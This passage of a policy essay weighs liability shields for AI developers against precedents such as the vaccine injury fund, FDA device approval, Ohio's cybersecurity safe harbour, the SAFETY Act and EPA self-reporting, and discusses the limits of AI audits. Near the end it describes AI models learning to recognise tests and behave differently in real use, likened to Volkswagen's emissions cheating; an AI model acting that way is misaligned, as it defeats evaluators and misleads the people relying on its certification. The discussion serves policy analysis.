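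The fund has paid out about $5.6 billion, including lawyers' fees, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the health agency that runs it. Claimants have won compensation in half of the 26,670 petitions decided since 1988, and the average award was about $378,000. Many of those who lost had blamed vaccines for autism, a claim the court rejected after hearing test cases. Among decided petitions filed between 2006 and 2024, 74% succeeded.

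But the process is slow. The law gives the official who hears a case 240 days to decide it, with limited exceptions, but HRSA reports that cases take two to three years on average. Congress has never raised the $250,000 limits on payments for death and for pain and suffering, and inflation has cut their value to about a third of what it was. The critique *Response to Vaccine Immunity* adds that the scheme often left victims with nothing.

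The government runs a second compensation scheme for Covid vaccines and other emergency products, whose makers have an even stronger shield. The scheme had decided 8,004 claims by June 1, 2026 and found 149 of them, less than 2%, eligible for compensation, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). The two schemes' success rates are not strictly comparable, because the products and claims differ, and some claimants to the emergency scheme never sent in their medical records. Still, a fund does little for victims who give up their right to sue if its rules exclude most of them.

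An AI fund would find it harder than the vaccine fund does to trace an injury to a product. A nurse records which vaccine a patient received and when, and doctors know which injuries to look for. The victim of a cyberattack may not know which model the attacker used, and no official table could list every harm a general-purpose model might cause. A fund would be easier to run for narrower products, such as software that reads medical scans. Vaccine makers had also begun to leave the market before Congress acted, whereas the leading AI developers are still expanding.

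### Doctors who follow guidelines

A safe harbour for doctors would protect them from malpractice claims if they followed an accepted clinical guideline. Several AI bills propose similar protection for developers who follow a safety standard.

Kachalia and colleagues (2014), in *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety*, examined 266 closed malpractice claims from Oregon. They found that a safe harbor rule would have changed the outcome in the doctor's favour in only 1% of the claims, or about three. Healthcare Dive also reports three claims, but out of 970, which would be about 0.3%.

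The effect is small because a safe harbour changes the outcome of a claim only if a guideline covers the patient's condition, the doctor followed it, and the doctor would otherwise have lost. If each of these were true of a fifth of claims, independently of the others, all three would be true of fewer than one claim in a hundred. In practice, the second makes the third less likely, since a doctor who followed a good guideline would often win anyway.

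Maine tried a liability shield for doctors in the 1990s. Doctors in four specialties could join and use official guidelines as a defence. Most of those eligible joined, but state officials later found no measurable effect on claims, settlement costs or insurance premiums. High take-up is therefore weak evidence that a shield works, especially when doctors give up almost nothing to join.

The Oregon study's title suggests a different benefit, that doctors might follow guidelines more often and injure fewer patients. That could explain why liability costs fall by more than 5% in another Oregon projection, cited in EMRA's *Creating safe harbors rethinking tort reform*. Neither study was based on observing doctors working under a safe harbour.

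There is better evidence that doctors respond to how the law defines careful practice. The economist Michael Frakes studied states that stopped judging doctors by local custom and began judging them by national standards. Compared with other states, these states closed 30% to 50% of the gap between their use of various treatments and the national average. Treatment rates rose in states that had started below the average and fell in those that had started above it. A legal standard can change behaviour a great deal, but it moves people towards whatever the standard requires. If an AI standard leaves out an important precaution, developers may well leave it out too.

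Clinical guidelines also cover only part of medicine. *The Value of Clinical Practice Guidelines as Malpractice “Safe Harbors”* (Bovbjerg and Berenson, 2012) concluded that practical feasibility limits their reach. They have this limit even though medicine has many more cases to learn from than AI safety does.

### Medical devices that regulators have approved

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes. The riskiest, in Class III, usually need clinical trials and full approval, which costs a manufacturer $75 million on average. Most makers of Class II devices only have to show that a new device is similar to one already on sale, and most makers of Class I devices only have to register.

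In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a catheter burst in his artery. The Supreme Court ruled that full FDA approval blocks state-law claims over the features the agency has reviewed. Patients can still sue a company that broke the FDA's rules. Unlike vaccine makers, device makers did not have to pay into a compensation fund in return, so a patient hurt by an approved design may be able to seek compensation only from the doctor.

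Manufacturers did not have to sign up for this protection, and they responded to it. Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, found that after the ruling, approvals rose in high-risk product categories relative to low-risk ones. Doctors also changed how they treated patients, in ways that suggest some of the liability had moved to them. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied 45 leading device companies and found that lawsuits over fully approved devices fell relative to those over risky devices that had taken the easier route.

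Neither result shows whether patients became less safe. The closest evidence comes from the 1990s, when the FDA moved some devices from Class II to Class I. Their makers faced fewer rules but lost most of the legal protection that Class II clearance gave at the time. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2023) compared these devices with several groups of similar ones and found that reports of malfunctions and injuries fell. The drop was greatest at larger companies, which have more to lose in court, as Shavell's work on judgment-proof companies would predict.

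Rogers also looked at a later group of devices that had no legal protection to lose, and their safety did not noticeably change when the FDA relaxed the rules for them. This makes the threat of lawsuits a more likely explanation for the earlier improvement than other effects of having fewer rules, such as making it easier to sell a better design. The main analysis doesn't adjust for how often doctors used each device, although the result held in a smaller set of devices where Rogers could adjust for this. The devices were also fairly simple, such as ventilator tubing.

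A shield therefore seems most harmful when it comes with a weak official check. The FDA's check for Class II devices asked only whether a device was similar to an older one, and manufacturers apparently took more care once they could be sued. Rogers's result is much weaker evidence about Class III devices, for which the FDA asks for clinical trials.

Lawsuits can also slow the introduction of new products. Galasso and Luo found that medical device companies were about 40% less likely to introduce a new product in a category while they were fighting a major lawsuit over it. These lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. Introductions recovered afterwards, and the slowdown did not spread to the companies' other products. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits also appeared safer, with a smaller share of reports involving deaths or injuries, though the data do not include how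 many patients used each device.

Liability can do more damage when it falls on a supplier. An earlier study by the same economists, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, looked at companies that sold plastics for medical implants. After the maker of a faulty jaw implant went bankrupt, patients sued its supplier, DuPont. Large suppliers then stopped selling to implant makers, because the sales earned them very little compared with what lawsuits might cost, and implant innovation fell sharply. The developer of a free open-weight model is in a similar position when someone builds a medical product on it. The implant case is better evidence for Ball's proposal to limit developers' liability for what other people do with a model than for shielding developers from the consequences of their own faults.

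Galasso and Luo also studied a database of 5.8 million incident reports that the FDA kept from the public between 1999 and 2019. Lawsuits became more likely as public reports of problems with a device increased, but hidden reports had no such effect. A government can therefore weaken liability without passing a shield, by keeping incident reports secret. Horvath, in *Medical Device Dangers*, argues that lawsuits in turn push manufacturers to find and disclose risks they would otherwise not study. If AI incident reports go only to a state agency, victims could likewise be less likely to sue.

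### Cybersecurity in Ohio

Ohio's Data Protection Act took effect in November 2018. If hackers steal a company's customer data, the company can defend itself against tort claims by showing that its written security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The programme can be simpler for a small business than for a bank. When the framework changes, the company has a year to update its programme.

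Ohio's cybersecurity law is the model for AI bills that rely on recognised frameworks. It appeals to legislators because they don't have to write a standard or pay inspectors. But no official checks a company's security programme in advance, and the company raises the defence only after someone sues, so Ohio has no register showing how many businesses changed their security because of the law. Counting successful defences would not show this either, since the law might work best at companies that never suffer a breach.

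The protection also applies only to claims brought under Ohio law or in Ohio's courts, but a national retailer that loses data will face claims from customers in every state. An AI developer would have the same problem with a shield from a single state. An Illinois law could not stop a Texas court from applying Texas law to an accident in Texas, so a state shield is a weak incentive to pay for an expensive audit.

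### Anti-terrorism products

After the September 11 attacks in 2001, companies worried that victims of a future attack would sue them if their scanners or security services failed to stop it. The SAFETY Act of 2002 lets the Department of Homeland Security review these products and services and give legal protection to the companies that sell the ones it approves.

There are two levels of protection. Under the basic level, designation, the department decides how much insurance the seller must carry, and that amount is the most the seller can owe after an attack. Suppose a company sells scanners to a stadium and must carry $50 million of insurance. If terrorists get a bomb past the scanners and cause $2 billion in losses, victims can recover at most $50 million from the seller and cannot sue the stadium for relying on the scanners. Under the higher level, certification, the seller is presumed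 to owe nothing unless it deceived the department when it applied.

Of these schemes, this one looks most like a liability shield for AI catastrophes. It deals with rare disasters that criminals cause, and an expert agency examines the product first. It also covers software, and in 2015 the department certified products from the cybersecurity company FireEye.

The department has approved hundreds of products and services, so sellers evidently value the protection. The approvals do not show that the products became safer or that their makers would have withheld them without the protection. Approvals usually last five to eight years, and a seller that significantly changes its product has to tell the department.

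Courts have barely tested the SAFETY Act's liability shield. After a gunman killed 60 people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, MGM Resorts, which owned the site, argued that the law protected it because its security contractor was certified. The protection requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to declare the attack an act of terrorism, and the Secretary had not done so. MGM settled with the victims for up to $800 million, mostly its insurers' money, before any court ruled on its argument. A developer with a similar AI shield might pay for years of compliance without knowing whether the protection would hold.

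### Companies that report their own pollution

The US Environmental Protection Agency offers a smaller reward. Under a 1995 policy, a company that finds its own violation, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly can avoid the part of the fine based on how serious the violation was. The agency can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. If a factory saved $300,000 by not installing a filter and would otherwise owe another $200,000 for seriousness, the policy would cut its fine from $500,000 to $300,000. Neighbours who became ill could still sue. Companies cannot use the policy for repeated violations or those that caused serious harm.

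Thousands of facilities have reported their own violations. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared these with violations the EPA found itself and concluded that the typical self-reported violation was relatively small, often a failure to file paperwork. Companies may be hiding serious violations, or they may have fewer of them.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if the government had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action. They later found that facilities that reported violations went on to comply better and pollute less. But a study of Michigan factories by Mary Evans and colleagues found that internal audits had no significant effect on long-term compliance with hazardous waste rules. Self-reporting may help companies that already intend to improve, and it seems to depend on the risk that inspectors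 will find the violation first.

### Why the results differed

Four things explain much of the difference: whether anyone could specify good practice, who checked it, whether victims had another source of money, and how a company could lose its protection.

| Scheme | Can rules specify good practice? | Who checks? | Who else can pay victims? | What ends protection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | Yes, for each product | FDA, before sale | A tax-funded scheme | Faulty manufacture, fraud, some rule-breaking |
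| Clinical guidelines | For some conditions | A court, afterwards | Usually only the patient's own insurer | Departing from the guideline |
| Class III devices | Yes, for each product | FDA, before sale | Sometimes the doctor | Breaking FDA requirements |
| Ohio cybersecurity | In outline | A court, afterwards | Sometimes a bank, for card fraud | Falling behind the framework |
| SAFETY Act | Yes, for each product | Homeland Security, before approval | The seller's insurer, up to the cap | Fraud, expiry, unreported changes |
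| Pollution reports | Yes, in detailed rules | The company, then the EPA | The company itself, if they sue | Late reports, repeated violations |

The vaccine scheme does best on the first three criteria, and it has kept manufacturers in the market while paying thousands of claimants. Class III medical devices go through a similarly thorough check but have no compensation fund, so injured patients bear more of the cost. The guideline schemes changed very little because their standards covered too few cases. Pollution reporting concedes the least to companies because it only reduces a fine.

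### Can anyone specify and audit safe AI development?

An Ohio-style checklist could cover parts of AI safety. A standard can require a developer to restrict access to its weights, record what its models do on its own network, report serious incidents, and test whether each new model can help with biological weapons. An auditor can check whether the developer did these things.

It is much harder to specify which test results make a model safe enough to release. The FDA approves a catheter for one purpose, and its reviewers can look at how patients in a trial fared. A general-purpose model has many uses, and some of the harms it might contribute to, such as a pandemic, can't be tested in a trial. The standard will also miss ordinary failures. In the cold-storage accident, the developer's own tests showed that its model misread certain sensors, but a general safety standard is unlikely to cover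 refrigeration, so the developer could have complied fully while ignoring a fault it knew about.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of assurance that an audit could provide. At the lowest, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They want the leading developers to reach the second level soon, where auditors would have more access to confidential information and examine more of how the company manages risk. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

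Today's AI audits are therefore closer to the Class II check than to a clinical trial. Brundage and colleagues add that standards for working with outside assessors are still at an early stage, and that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Audits like these are a weak basis for telling a court to ignore a victim's evidence. The annual audits that Illinois will require should show more clearly what auditors can find.

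A product can mislead even an honest auditor. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only during it. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but an AI model may learn to tell a test from real use without anyone intending it. The International AI Safety Report 2026 warned that models were doing this more often. A certificate based on a fixed set of tests could then protect a developer whose model behaves differently once customers have it.

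Most victims of AI accidents have no other source of payment, because no fund exists for them and many insurers are pulling back. If a legislature gave developers full immunity now, people hurt by AI would be in much the same position as patients hurt by an approved medical device, except that the AI would not have gone through the years of testing that device approval requires.

Protection would also have to end quickly when the facts changed. A vaccine can stay the same for decades, while a developer may alter a hosted model several times a month. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. A legislature could apply the same rule to legal protection, much as the SAFETY Act requires sellers to report significant changes. But developers want a safe harbour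 in large part for the certainty, and protection that might lapse every few weeks would give them little of it.

Open-weight models change less because the published file stays the same, so an audit of it should remain accurate for longer. But the audit is a poor guide to copies that users have modified. If someone later discovers a dangerous flaw, the government can withdraw the developer's protection but not the model. The threat of losing protection therefore has to influence the developer before release, which makes a careful first audit much more important.

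Narrower protections would depend less on audits that nobody can yet perform. Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour for researchers and auditors who test models in good faith, provided they follow established practices. A regulator could also copy the EPA and reduce fines for developers that promptly report a dangerous flaw and fix it, while leaving victims free to sue. Short and Toffel's results suggest this would work much better if developers expected inspectors to visit.
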